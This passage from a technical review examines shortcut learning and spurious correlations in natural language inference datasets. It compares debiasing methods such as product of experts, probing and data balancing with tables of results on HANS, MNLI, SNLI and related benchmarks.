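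The edits are imperfect. A human reviewer judged that 5 of 50 edited NLI pairs no longer had the same label. GPT-4o also removed several patterns at once when they occurred together, so the effect measured for one rule may be partly due to another.

Testing the classifier is most useful where simple features are legitimate. In film reviews, words such as "terrible" predict a negative label because they express the opinion the classifier is meant to detect. The statistical step selected many such words, but none of the 13 rules tested on two sentiment datasets passed the last step. When GPT-4o removed the words and kept the opinion, BERT's predictions hardly changed. A weak bias-only model could treat these reviews as biased just because they are easy to classify.

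A shallow bias-only model takes as input only which rules apply to each sentence pair, and the main model is trained with it using product of experts (PoE). Over three runs, BERT's average accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 63.8%, and the debiased model's standard deviation was 4.1 points. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.6% to 83.7%. On non-entailment cases with lexical overlap, average accuracy rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, but the three debiased runs varied widely, scoring 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4%. RoBERTa started at 74.5% on HANS and gained 3.5 points.

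BERT's gain is large partly because its baseline was weak. The debiased model scored only 1.4 points higher on HANS than the ordinary BERT in Clark and colleagues' 2019 experiments. Short training may be one reason for the weak baseline. Five epochs with batches of 1,024 examples come to about 1,900 updates, but the learning rate was supposed to take 2,000 steps to rise to its full value.

*UNMASK* also compares its rules with simpler ways of finding shortcuts, using PoE and BERT each time. One simpler method uses word statistics to select the ten words most strongly associated with a label.

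| Source of the bias-only features | MNLI | HANS | HANS lexical overlap, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 84.6 | 52.4 | 9.5 |
| Word statistics | 84.0 | 60.5 | 40.1 |
| Word statistics with the statistical test | 84.1 | 60.5 | 39.6 |
| Language model's rules without filtering | 84.3 | 60.5 | 39.9 |
| *UNMASK* | 83.7 | 63.8 | 54.3 |

Using word statistics alone produced about 8 of the 11 points gained on HANS. The three simpler methods had only one run each, and the weakest of the three *UNMASK* runs scored below all of them on lexical overlap, so the remaining difference could be chance. Word statistics also helped surprisingly much on the lexical overlap cases, even though a list of single words cannot measure overlap, so a gain on HANS is weak evidence that a method found the overlap shortcut.

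On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, whether *UNMASK*'s rules did better than simpler alternatives depended on the debiasing method. With PoE, accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of label and mentioned demographic group was 66.0% using *UNMASK*'s rules and 69.3% using word statistics. With a method that retrains only the classifier's last layer on balanced groups, it was 71.8% using *UNMASK*'s rules and 68.2% using the best simpler alternative.

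MNLI is an easy test of whether a language model can discover unknown shortcuts, because GPT-4o's training data probably included papers about the overlap and negation shortcuts. The method also cannot find a shortcut that is hard to write as a simple rule, such as one based on topic or style. A weak bias-only model could in principle learn such a shortcut, but we could not tell from its predictions what it had learned.

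## Does a debiased model stop relying on the shortcut?

When a model scores higher on a challenge set, its predictions may depend less on the shortcut, or it may have switched to a different one, and the score alone does not show which. Even if its predictions no longer follow the shortcut, its internal representation of a sentence pair may still contain that shortcut. The improvement may also be limited to the one test that penalises the shortcut. Researchers have measured these possibilities separately, with quite different results.

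### Do the predictions still follow the shortcut?

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues computed the cross-entropy loss of the main model and the bias-only model on every example, then measured the Pearson correlation between the two models' losses. A main model that relies on the shortcut does well and badly on the same examples as the bias-only model, so the correlation is high. Both debiased focal loss (DFL) and product of experts (PoE) gave a lower correlation than ordinary training. The method with the lower correlation also had the better challenge score. This was PoE on MNLI's hard examples and DFL on HANS.

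The result is less informative than it looks, because both losses reward the main model less for doing well where the bias-only model succeeds, which makes a drop in the correlation almost guaranteed. Some of the correlation is also harmless, since some examples are easy for any model. And a model that had learned the shortcut in reverse would have a lower correlation than one that ignored it.

*UNMASK* includes a more direct test: it edits a shortcut out of a sentence pair and measures how far the prediction moves. PoE reduced BERT's average shift by 51.7%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points over three runs, so about half of the measured reliance remained. Retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced groups of examples reduced the shift by 62.3%, but it lowered the MNLI score by 3.4 points and didn't improve robustness enough to make up for it. A smaller shift therefore doesn't guarantee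 better inference, and a model that became less confident about everything would also shift less.

### Another shortcut can take over

Nobody knows all the shortcuts in a real dataset, so Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six small, fully controlled tasks for *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*. Each task has a feature that fully determines the label, plus two planted shortcuts. In one task, the model must tell synonyms from antonyms in pairs such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and "What the group hate most is the illness". The first shortcut is a single word. Replacing "hate" with "like" indicates entailment, and replacing it with "love" indicates non-entailment. The second is overlap between the sentences, which begin with the same phrase if the label is entailment and with different phrases otherwise.

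They debiased BERT against only the first shortcut, treating the second as unknown. The table shows how often predictions matched the label that each shortcut indicates, first for the targeted shortcut and then for the unknown one. A model that ignores a shortcut scores 50%.

| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | PoE | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which first number is greater | 98.6 / 53.4 | 50.1 / 59.0 | 50.2 / 60.3 | 52.5 / 58.7 |
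| Which sum is greater | 97.8 / 60.6 | 49.9 / 90.4 | 49.9 / 62.7 | 59.0 / 56.3 |
| Divisibility of sums | 97.9 / 68.7 | 50.1 / 99.5 | 50.2 / 99.2 | 54.7 / 76.0 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 90.2 / 75.0 | 48.6 / 99.9 | 49.5 / 100.0 | 41.8 / 82.5 |
| Logic with "and" and "or" | 84.7 / 63.7 | 49.2 / 90.4 | 49.5 / 74.6 | 55.3 / 62.7 |
| Common-sense pronouns | 92.4 / 72.7 | 47.4 / 100.0 | 47.7 / 100.0 | 68.3 / 65.2 |

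Reweighting and PoE almost eliminated reliance on the targeted shortcut, but increased reliance on the hidden one in all six tasks. Confidence regularisation left more reliance on the targeted shortcut, but increased reliance on the hidden one in only three tasks. Nearly all of these models would have appeared successful on a challenge set for the targeted shortcut.

This may happen because the training losses give little weight to examples that the first shortcut solves, so the model learns mainly from the rest, where the second shortcut still predicts the label and is often easier to learn than the task. Accuracy on test data without the shortcuts hardly improved with any method, rising by at most 2.5 points. On the divisibility and common-sense tasks, BERT's accuracy was at chance both before and after debiasing.

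On the logic task, by contrast, ordinary BERT solved every example in the unbiased test set but followed the targeted shortcut 85% of the time when it was present. A model that can solve a task without a shortcut may therefore still use one.

Planted shortcuts are cleaner than natural ones, but a similar pattern appears in real NLI data. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on MNLI with separate bias-only models for word overlap, the hypothesis alone and sentence length. They ran every debiased model on the same broad set of tests. The table gives the PoE results as medians of three runs.

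| Test | Ordinary | Overlap | Hypothesis-only | Sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 71.0 | 63.8 | 59.5 |
| SNLI hard | 72.2 | 71.4 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| MNLI pairs with misleading word patterns | 73.9 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| Pairs with misleading word combinations | 65.4 | 64.2 | 68.9 | 66.9 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 85.6 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
| Premise and hypothesis swapped | 82.6 | 81.7 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
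| Mismatched sentence lengths | 82.2 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 82.7 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 80.9 |

Debiasing against overlap raised HANS accuracy by 7.2 points but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on MNLI pairs where the words suggest the wrong label. This drop is consistent with the model relying more on individual words after debiasing. Debiasing against sentence length lowered the HANS score by 4.3 points, or 6.9 with reweighting. Most of the other differences are small enough to be chance.

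Liu and colleagues conclude that each method helped on the tests for the shortcut it targets. Their table doesn't fully support this, because PoE with the hypothesis-only model scored slightly below ordinary BERT on both SNLI's hard subset and the misleading word patterns.

Liu and colleagues found no strategy that helped on every test, even when they targeted all three shortcuts at once. Combining the three bias-only models in one product of experts gave 61.5% on HANS, and multiplying their example weights gave 54.6%, both worse than ordinary training. The best results came from training three models with reweighting, one per shortcut, and combining them at test time. This ensemble scored 72.5% on HANS and fell below ordinary BERT on only one of the seven challenge tests. But ensembles usually beat single models, and the comparison did not include an ensemble of three ordinary BERTs, so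 some of the gain may come from ensembling alone.

### What the representation still contains

Before predicting a label, BERT turns the sentence pair into a vector. To test what this vector contains, researchers freeze the model and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from the vector alone. If a linear probe can predict whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise, the vector contains this information in an easily readable form.

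Mendelson and Belinkov probed for three properties: full word overlap, the hypothesis appearing as a subsequence of the premise, and any of 27 negation words appearing in the hypothesis or claim. They balanced each probing dataset so that half the examples had the property.

A probe's accuracy is a crude measure, since a probe with enough training data may extract even information that is hard to find. They therefore also measured description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Each yes-or-no label takes one bit without a probe and $-\log_2 p$ bits with one, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A label given a probability of 90% therefore takes 0.15 bits.

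The probe has to learn from the labels already sent. The first 2% of labels cost one bit each. A probe trained on them encodes the next portion, a new probe trained on everything sent so far encodes the one after that, and so on to the end. The total is short only if a probe can learn the property from few examples. For $N$ examples and $K$ possible labels,

$$\text{compression} = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\text{total bits used}}.$$

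The table shows compression averaged over five runs. Higher compression means the shortcut is easier to read out. For the 18,542 MNLI training pairs in the overlap task, a compression of 3.2 means about 5,800 bits, and 4.9 means about 3,800.

| Model | MNLI overlap | MNLI subsequence | SNLI overlap | SNLI subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Pretrained BERT, no NLI training | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
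| Ordinary NLI training | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| DFL, overlap features | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| PoE, overlap features | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Confidence regularisation, briefly trained BERT | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| DFL, frozen TinyBERT | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| DFL, TinyBERT trained end to end | 4.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| PoE, frozen TinyBERT | 3.6 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| PoE, TinyBERT trained end to end | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.7 |

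Ordinary training on NLI already makes the shortcuts much easier to read out, and on MNLI every debiasing method made them easier still. On SNLI, confidence regularisation and DFL with a frozen TinyBERT gave lower compression than ordinary training, and several of the increases were within the variation between runs. For overlap, only DFL with overlap features clearly raised compression on SNLI.

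For negation, every debiased model had higher compression than ordinary BERT on all three datasets. The increase was large on SNLI (from 3.5 to between 4.4 and 5.2), modest on MNLI (from 2.4 to between 2.6 and 2.9) and very small for some methods on FEVER (from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31).

Mendelson and Belinkov also make the stronger claim that the more successfully a method debiases predictions, the more accessible the shortcut becomes. They correlated each model's compression with its gain on the matching challenge set. Six of the seven correlations were positive, between 0.29 and 0.76. The seventh, for negation on MNLI, was −0.26, because compression rose even in models that did no better on the hard subset. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, too few for any to reach the usual 5% significance level.

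Better evidence comes from varying the strength of a single method. Raising DFL's $\gamma$ from 1 to 4 on MNLI increased compression for overlap and subsequence. This makes sense if the high $\gamma$ has reversed the shortcut, because a model that uses high overlap as evidence against entailment must still detect the overlap.

On nine probing tasks for general properties such as tense and the number of the subject, the debiased models' average compression was only slightly higher than ordinary BERT's, mostly within the variation between runs. For tense, it rose from 2.38 to 2.52. Debiasing therefore did not simply make the models represent everything more clearly.

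Mendelson and Belinkov point out that an accessible shortcut is not necessarily a fault. Inference depends on whether a sentence contains a negation, and the probe does not show how the model uses that information. Ravichander and colleagues studied behaviour for that reason. The finding would matter more for social biases, because information about a person's group could remain in vectors that others reuse for new purposes.

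Attempts to erase the shortcut from a model's representations suggest that the model needs some of the information they remove. Belinkov and others had earlier trained the InferSent encoder so that a classifier could not predict the label from the hypothesis vector. In a comparison by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, this method scored 66.3% on SNLI's hard subset, against 68.9% for ordinary training and 73.7% for PoE. *UNMASK* tested LEACE, which removes chosen features from a model's vectors with a linear projection. With LEACE, BERT lost about 15 points on MNLI and gained five on HANS, less than half of PoE's gain.

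### Do the gains carry over to other data?

A model that has replaced a shortcut with better inference should also improve on datasets not built to expose that shortcut. In the transfer experiment by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, DFL and PoE each improved the SNLI-trained BERT on ten of the 12 other test sets, which included science questions, image captions, pronoun resolution and duplicate questions. Averaged over all 12, the gains were about 1.0 point for DFL and 0.8 for PoE. On the pronoun dataset, DFL raised accuracy from 49.5% to 50.7%, which is still about chance. With InferSent, DFL improved results on ten sets and PoE on nine.

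These gains depend on tuning the debiasing strength on held-out data from each target dataset or a closely related one. The results therefore show what a developer with labelled examples from the target data could gain, but such a developer could also train on those examples.

Liu and colleagues did not tune on the target data, and their transfer results are worse. Ordinary BERT averaged 58.0 on four general tests, three of which are among the 12 sets above. All six debiased models scored lower, between 56.6 and 57.9. The two studies also used different training data, so the lack of tuning may not be the only reason for the difference.

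The results in *UNMASK* (2026) are no more encouraging. PoE raised BERT's HANS score by 11 points but barely changed BERT's accuracy on SNLI (80.1% to 80.2%). SNLI shares many of MNLI's artefacts, so a large gain there was unlikely. A harder test applied the MNLI models to other tasks without further training, choosing the label with the highest entailment score for each text.

| Task | Main model | Ordinary | PoE | Change |
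|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | 81.2 | 82.0 | +0.8 |
| | RoBERTa | 81.2 | 79.7 | −1.5 |
| News topics | BERT | 66.8 | 61.0 | −5.8 |
| | RoBERTa | 57.6 | 55.8 | −1.8 |

BERT's scores on news topics varied by five to eight points between runs, so even the largest drop could be chance. *UNMASK* suggests that debiasing may remove surface patterns that are useful in other tasks. Either way, there is no sign of a general improvement in judging entailment.

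### Can a test score reveal reliance on a shortcut?

Transfer experiments rely on the assumption that a model which uses shortcuts will do worse on other datasets. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested this assumption in question answering. They evaluated widely downloaded models trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and others that they trained themselves. For each of five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question, they split SQuAD's validation set by whether the shortcut leads to the right answer. They measured a model's reliance on the shortcut as the relative drop in its accuracy from the examples where the shortcut works to those where it fails.

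They then ranked the models by reliance and by accuracy on each of several datasets, and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

| Dataset used to rank the models | Agreement with the ranking by reliance ($\tau$) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
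| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD validation set (in-distribution) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

A $\tau$ of 0.81 means that the two rankings agree on about 90% of pairs, while 0.09 means about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Two of the five out-of-distribution datasets, NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, were much worse for choosing a model than SQuAD's own validation set. The top model on either one could rely on shortcuts 23% more than the best available model.

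One reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset in turn and measured its reliance on the SQuAD shortcuts. The average drop in accuracy was 3.2% after training on SQuAD itself, but 15.3% after TriviaQA and 16.2% after SearchQA. If a shortcut also works on the new data, relying on it can raise a model's score there. TriviaQA was nevertheless the best dataset for ranking models, so a dataset can still be useful for detecting shortcuts even if models learn them from it.

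This criticism applies more to the 12 transfer datasets than to purpose-built challenge sets such as HANS. But HANS covers only one family of shortcuts, so it cannot show whether a model has switched to another. Splitting ordinary validation data by shortcut, as Štefánik and colleagues did, avoids the artificial sentences of HANS but also requires a list of known shortcuts. Their list for NLI has only three, all from the paper that introduced HANS, and omits even the telltale words in hypotheses.

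## Why are spurious correlations in language data so hard to remove?

Negation words predict contradiction in SNLI partly because crowd workers negated captions to save time, and partly because negation changes what a sentence means. Debiasing should remove only the effect of the workers' habit, but word counts combine both effects. He et al. therefore locate the bias in the relation between the word and the label, and warn that deleting the word may destroy the sentence's meaning.

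### Words that matter but do not settle the label

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe shortcut features with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity: among examples that have both the feature and the label, how often would the label change if something else took the feature's place?
- The probability of sufficiency: among examples that have neither, how often would adding the feature produce the label?

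The director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, so it is irrelevant to whether the review is positive. Negation has high necessity but low sufficiency. "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise in which the differential compounds over time, and a reader needs to see the "not" to know this. But adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis does not reliably create a contradiction.

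Word overlap is also necessary in this sense. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but changing "actor" to "teacher" or "paid" to "liked" in the hypothesis makes the pair neutral. Joshi and colleagues mostly judge necessity by reasoning about such examples, because measuring it would require people to label many edited sentences.

A good model's prediction should stay the same when an irrelevant feature changes but should often change when a necessary one does, which also makes necessary features harder to test. HANS holds overlap constant, so it has to vary something else to get different labels, and whatever it varies may itself be difficult for the model. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI and found 56.2% accuracy on HANS's non-entailment cases, but 93.6% on MNLI's own non-entailment pairs with high overlap. For BERT, the figures were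 12.9% and 82.5%. They attribute the gap to constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive. The MNLI figures may also overstate the models' ability, since many of its high-overlap non-entailment pairs contain a negation that gives away the label.

### Should a single word ever predict a label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a stricter view. In a language understanding task, they argue, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and a positive review. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can occur in negated or sarcastic sentences and judges the whole text. They call a task a competency problem if each feature $x_i$ alone leaves all the labels in the set $Y$ equally likely:

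$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{|Y|}.$$

They also argue that people can hardly avoid violating this condition when they create data. Suppose that a word occurs equally often with two labels in an unbiased pool of examples. A writer draws examples from the pool, but whenever the word comes with label 0, the writer rejects the example with probability $r$ and draws again. Among the accepted examples that contain the word, the share with label 1 is

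$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1-r)/2} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

With $r = 0.1$, the share is 52.6%. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share there and makes its deviation from 50% easier to detect and easier for a model to learn. The expected deviation is about half a standard error after 100 occurrences of the word, and more than five standard errors after 10,000.

The same reasoning provides a test for artefacts. If a word occurs $n$ times and a share $\hat p$ of these occurrences has a given label, the deviation from the expected share $p_0$, in standard errors, is

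$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

If a word occurs 900 times in a dataset with three balanced labels, and 40% of those occurrences have the same label, that share is 6.67 percentage points above the expected 33.3%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.222/900}$, or 1.57 points, so the deviation is 4.2 standard errors. This would be very strong evidence of a correlation if only one word were tested. But Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, and correcting for the number of tests puts the threshold at about five standard errors. The word would fall just short, but it would pass with the same 40% share over about 1,230 occurrences. A word seen 100 times needs a share of about 57%, and one seen 10,000 times needs only 36%.

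Many SNLI words exceed the threshold, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to" (neutral) and "there" and "near" (entailment). Earlier analyses had ranked words by the share alone and missed many of them. To see whether models use these words, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to an SNLI-trained model. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher for the high-$z$ words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, and the high-$z$ groups probably also include strong cues such as "nobody", so the experiment does not isolate the effect of weak correlations.

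### How far can balancing go?

If every word-label correlation is spurious, the obvious remedy is to balance the data until none remains. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that balancing single words does too little and balancing everything does too much. Their example of too little is a sentiment dataset with four texts:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
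| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the dataset meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can still memorise the four word pairs without learning what "not" does. It may then label "not very good" as positive because the phrase contains "very good".

Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this, but it would also remove what the model should learn. Suppose the label is 1 when two binary features differ and 0 when they match. Neither feature predicts the label alone, but together they determine it. If each combination had to occur equally often with both labels, the model would have nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination of features up to the length of the longest text removes all signal. Nobody proposes going that far, and Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open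 whether some intermediate level would work. The more practical difficulty is that the counts are the same whether the model has memorised "not good", which is a shortcut, or composed it from its parts, which is a sound inference.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that balancing is desirable. Texts leave much unstated, and readers fill the gaps with defaults, such as the assumption that people are happy to receive a gift. A model trained on data without such regularities would have no defaults to use. They do want models to unlearn social stereotypes, though, and they accept that balancing can remove some shortcuts and improve generalisation. They recommend adding more examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, letting models abstain when the context is insufficient, and relying less on fine-tuning with large datasets.

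Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies to Gardner and colleagues with a toy grammar for reviews such as "the pizza was delicious". "Pizza" may predict a positive label because the reviewers happen to like pizza. Replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment, and the correlation could easily reverse among other reviewers. "Delicious" predicts a positive label because of what it means. If positive and negative reviews are equally common and one in ten of each negates its adjective, 90% of the reviews containing "delicious" are positive. Reviewers would have to negate half of their descriptions for neither the adjective nor the negation to predict the label. Even then, adding or removing "not" would reverse the sentiment of any individual review, so a word can affect the label without being correlated with it.

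Eisenstein concludes that statistics alone cannot identify the harmful correlations, and that someone must know which edits to a text should not change its label. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that a model should depend on a necessary word, and that it goes wrong when it ignores the other words that matter.

This disagreement is partly about goals. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built only to classify real reviews should use the word "amazing". Their condition works well as a standard for test data, where it forces a model to combine words, but it is less convincing for training data because it would also require removing correlations that come from meaning.

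Joshi and colleagues tested balancing on MNLI by training RoBERTa-large only on pairs with high overlap, or only on pairs with low overlap, with all labels equally common. Overlap therefore could not predict the label, but models trained on high-overlap pairs still did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments. When they instead grouped the pairs by an irrelevant feature, a "!!" added to the end of the hypothesis, accuracy hardly differed between the groups. Overlap probably matters because high-overlap and low-overlap pairs tend to require different kinds of inference. A high-overlap entailment may only require knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while a low-overlap one may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. This is a harsh test of balancing, since a normal balanced dataset would contain both groups, but it shows that equal label counts don't make the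 groups equally easy to learn.

### Filtering out the easy examples

Filtering balances a dataset by deleting examples. When He and colleagues deleted the examples that their hypothesis-only model solved, BERT lost about 20 points on SNLI and 19 on MNLI. Those losses reflect both the removal of shortcuts and the reduction in data.

In *HypoNLI*, Liu and colleagues separated the two by comparing each filtered training set with a random sample of the same size. They filtered SNLI by deleting every training example whose hypothesis contained a pattern of up to three words, possibly with gaps, that occurs with one label more often than a chosen threshold. The table gives the accuracy of ESIM, a recurrent model, after training on a random sample and on the filtered data. Test examples are easy if all their strong patterns point to the correct label and hard if they all point to a wrong one.

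| Threshold | Data kept | All of SNLI | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 100% | 87.6 | 97.6 | 68.2 |
| 0.8 | 67.4% | 86.9 / 86.2 | 97.3 / 92.1 | 67.9 / 70.9 |
| 0.7 | 43.8% | 85.9 / 83.8 | 97.2 / 88.2 | 64.2 / 68.8 |
| 0.6 | 19.8% | 83.6 / 78.6 | 96.6 / 79.4 | 62.2 / 63.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 76.8 / 65.3 | 94.6 / 62.5 | 48.9 / 53.8 |

Filtered data always gave better results on hard examples than a random sample of the same size. Only the mildest filter clearly beat the full dataset, by 2.7 points, or about nine of the 327 hard test examples. Stricter filters removed so much data that the model lost more than it gained. Deleting every example with a pattern above 0.5 left 4% of SNLI, which shows how widespread these patterns are.

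A gentler filter keeps the examples on which a model's predictions fluctuate during training. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer significant word-label correlations, including weaker ones, in such a subset of SNLI than in a random sample of the same size. They also point out that filtering may nearly eliminate a word such as "nobody", which leaves the model almost no examples to learn its meaning from.

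Filtering also depends on the model used to do it. SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense, excluded answers that a set of simple classifiers could identify. The best model at its release scored 59%, and BERT soon reached 86%. On HellaSWAG, which was built with stronger filters, the best accuracy rose from 47% to 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe this as an arms race in which larger models find ever subtler correlations. We can't tell from the scores alone whether that or real progress on the task explains the gains.

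### Removing the feature from the representation

Another approach is to keep the data unchanged and try to erase the shortcut from the model's internal vectors. *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) tests two versions of this approach with InferSent, which encodes each sentence separately.

In one version, an extra classifier learns to predict the label from the hypothesis vector. Training reverses its gradient before passing it to the encoder, so the encoder learns to make that prediction harder. Accuracy on SNLI fell only slightly, from 84.2% to 83.6%, and the extra classifier did badly, as intended. But when Belinkov and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors, it did nearly as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. The encoder had learned to make one particular classifier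 fail, but its vectors still contained the information needed to predict the label. Even an encoder with random weights allowed 63.3% accuracy, probably because the pretrained word vectors already identify the words that hint at the label.

The other version replaces some premises with random ones and penalises the encoder when the model still predicts the original label. Even with the settings that did best on validation data, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 78.3% on SNLI and from 68.0% to 55.6% on its hard subset, so the model lost most on the examples that debiasing is meant to help. Stronger settings removed more information about the label but lowered accuracy further. A neutral hypothesis will often still be neutral with a random premise, so the method also penalises correct answers.

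Joshi and colleagues removed features more directly. They repeatedly trained a linear classifier to detect a feature, each time deleting from the vectors the direction the classifier used. Once word overlap was hard to detect, accuracy on high-overlap non-entailment pairs dropped sharply. Removing the irrelevant feature "!!" barely lowered accuracy.

The same distinction helps explain why Mendelson and Belinkov found shortcuts easier to read out of debiased models. To understand "not good", a model has to represent "not", even if "not" alone predicts the label only weakly. Joshi and colleagues measured compression in RoBERTa-large. Compression is higher when a feature is easier to read out.

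| Training | Word overlap | Planted "!!" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced subsample | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

No method made overlap harder to extract from the model. Balancing greatly reduced the trace of "!!", but product of experts reduced it only slightly and debiased focal loss didn't reduce it at all, so using these losses to break a correlation doesn't reliably remove even an irrelevant feature from the model.

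### Rewriting examples so that the label changes

Developers can add an edited version of an example with a telltale word, giving it a different label, instead of deleting the original. Under strong independence assumptions, Gardner and colleagues found that unless the original data is already unbiased, the only practical way to make the edited examples unbiased on their own is for the edits to change the label about half the time for each word. Edits to BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, came close, with a median of 43%, and nearly all the significant correlations disappeared. Edits to IMDb film reviews always changed the label, and the correlations looked much the same as before.

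Edits that always change the label can still work if they keep the word associated with the original label and the model also trains on the original examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) automated this for SNLI. It selected hypotheses containing the word pairs most strongly tied to a label, such as "nobody is". GPT-5-mini then changed each premise as little as possible to produce a different label. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it changed the premise so that two boys on a trampoline were indoors. Two language models had to approve each edit. This produced 14,631 new training pairs to go with the same number of originals.

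Fine-tuning on these pairs alone made ELECTRA-small worse on ordinary SNLI, so Román Jaimes mixed them with an equally large random sample of SNLI, redrawn each epoch. Consistency in the table is the share of test cases in which the model labels both the original and the edited version correctly. A hypothesis-only model scores zero because it must give both versions the same label.

| Training | SNLI | Original and edited pairs | Consistency |
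|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Then fine-tuned on the new set alone | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Then fine-tuned on the new set mixed with SNLI | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

The gain of 17.5 points came with a loss of only one point on SNLI. However, the same procedure generated the training and test pairs, and Román Jaimes tested only one small model and did not use an independent challenge set. The new set also pairs "nobody is" equally often with contradiction and entailment but never with neutral, so the phrase still rules out one of the three labels. Only a sixth of the new set is neutral, compared with a third of SNLI. A model could therefore gain on the test by answering "neutral" less often, which may also partly explain why training on the new set alone lowered performance on SNLI so much.

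### Changing the author

Another common suggestion is to use more writers. Gardner and colleagues expect this to average out personal habits, but not habits that the writers share or that the instructions encourage. A dataset generated by one language model is an extreme case, because all the text comes from a single source with stable patterns.

Proebsting and Poliak gave the instructions written for SNLI's crowd workers to three 2023 models, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and did not filter the output. In a sample, they agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than for SNLI, so the individual examples were sound. But a hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 0.72 on SNLI and 0.88 on GPT-4's data. GPT-4 apparently used the same strategies as the crowd workers, but more uniformly.

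GPT-4 most often contradicted a caption by putting the people in a swimming pool. The word "swimming" occurs about 16,000 times in its training hypotheses, 92% of the time in contradictions, and roughly a third of its contradictions contain the word. Mistral often used "sitting on a bench" in the same way. Some patterns came from the prompt. In Llama's data, "someone" and "catch" are strong signs of a neutral hypothesis, and both words appear in the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis. For each of the three models, a simple word-counting classifier needed only ten words to exceed 60% accuracy.

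### What a hypothesis-only test can establish

A dataset on which hypothesis-only models fail may still contain artefacts. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) notes that SICK, an older NLI dataset, passes this test. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* shows how little a pass can mean. It describes a version of SNLI with one code letter added to each premise and another to each hypothesis:

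| Premise letter | Hypothesis letter B | Hypothesis letter D | Hypothesis letter F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each letter occurs with every label, so one letter alone doesn't predict the label, but the two together always determine it. A model that sees both sentences can score 100% using only the letters, without understanding either sentence, and no model that sees only one sentence can detect the pattern. The letters would also pass Gardner and colleagues' test for single words.

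Real data contains weaker versions of this. Adding only the premise's last noun to the input of a hypothesis-only BERT raised its accuracy on SNLI from 70.1% to 74.6%. That gain equals 15% of the examples the model had previously got wrong, which are the ones the usual procedure would label hard.

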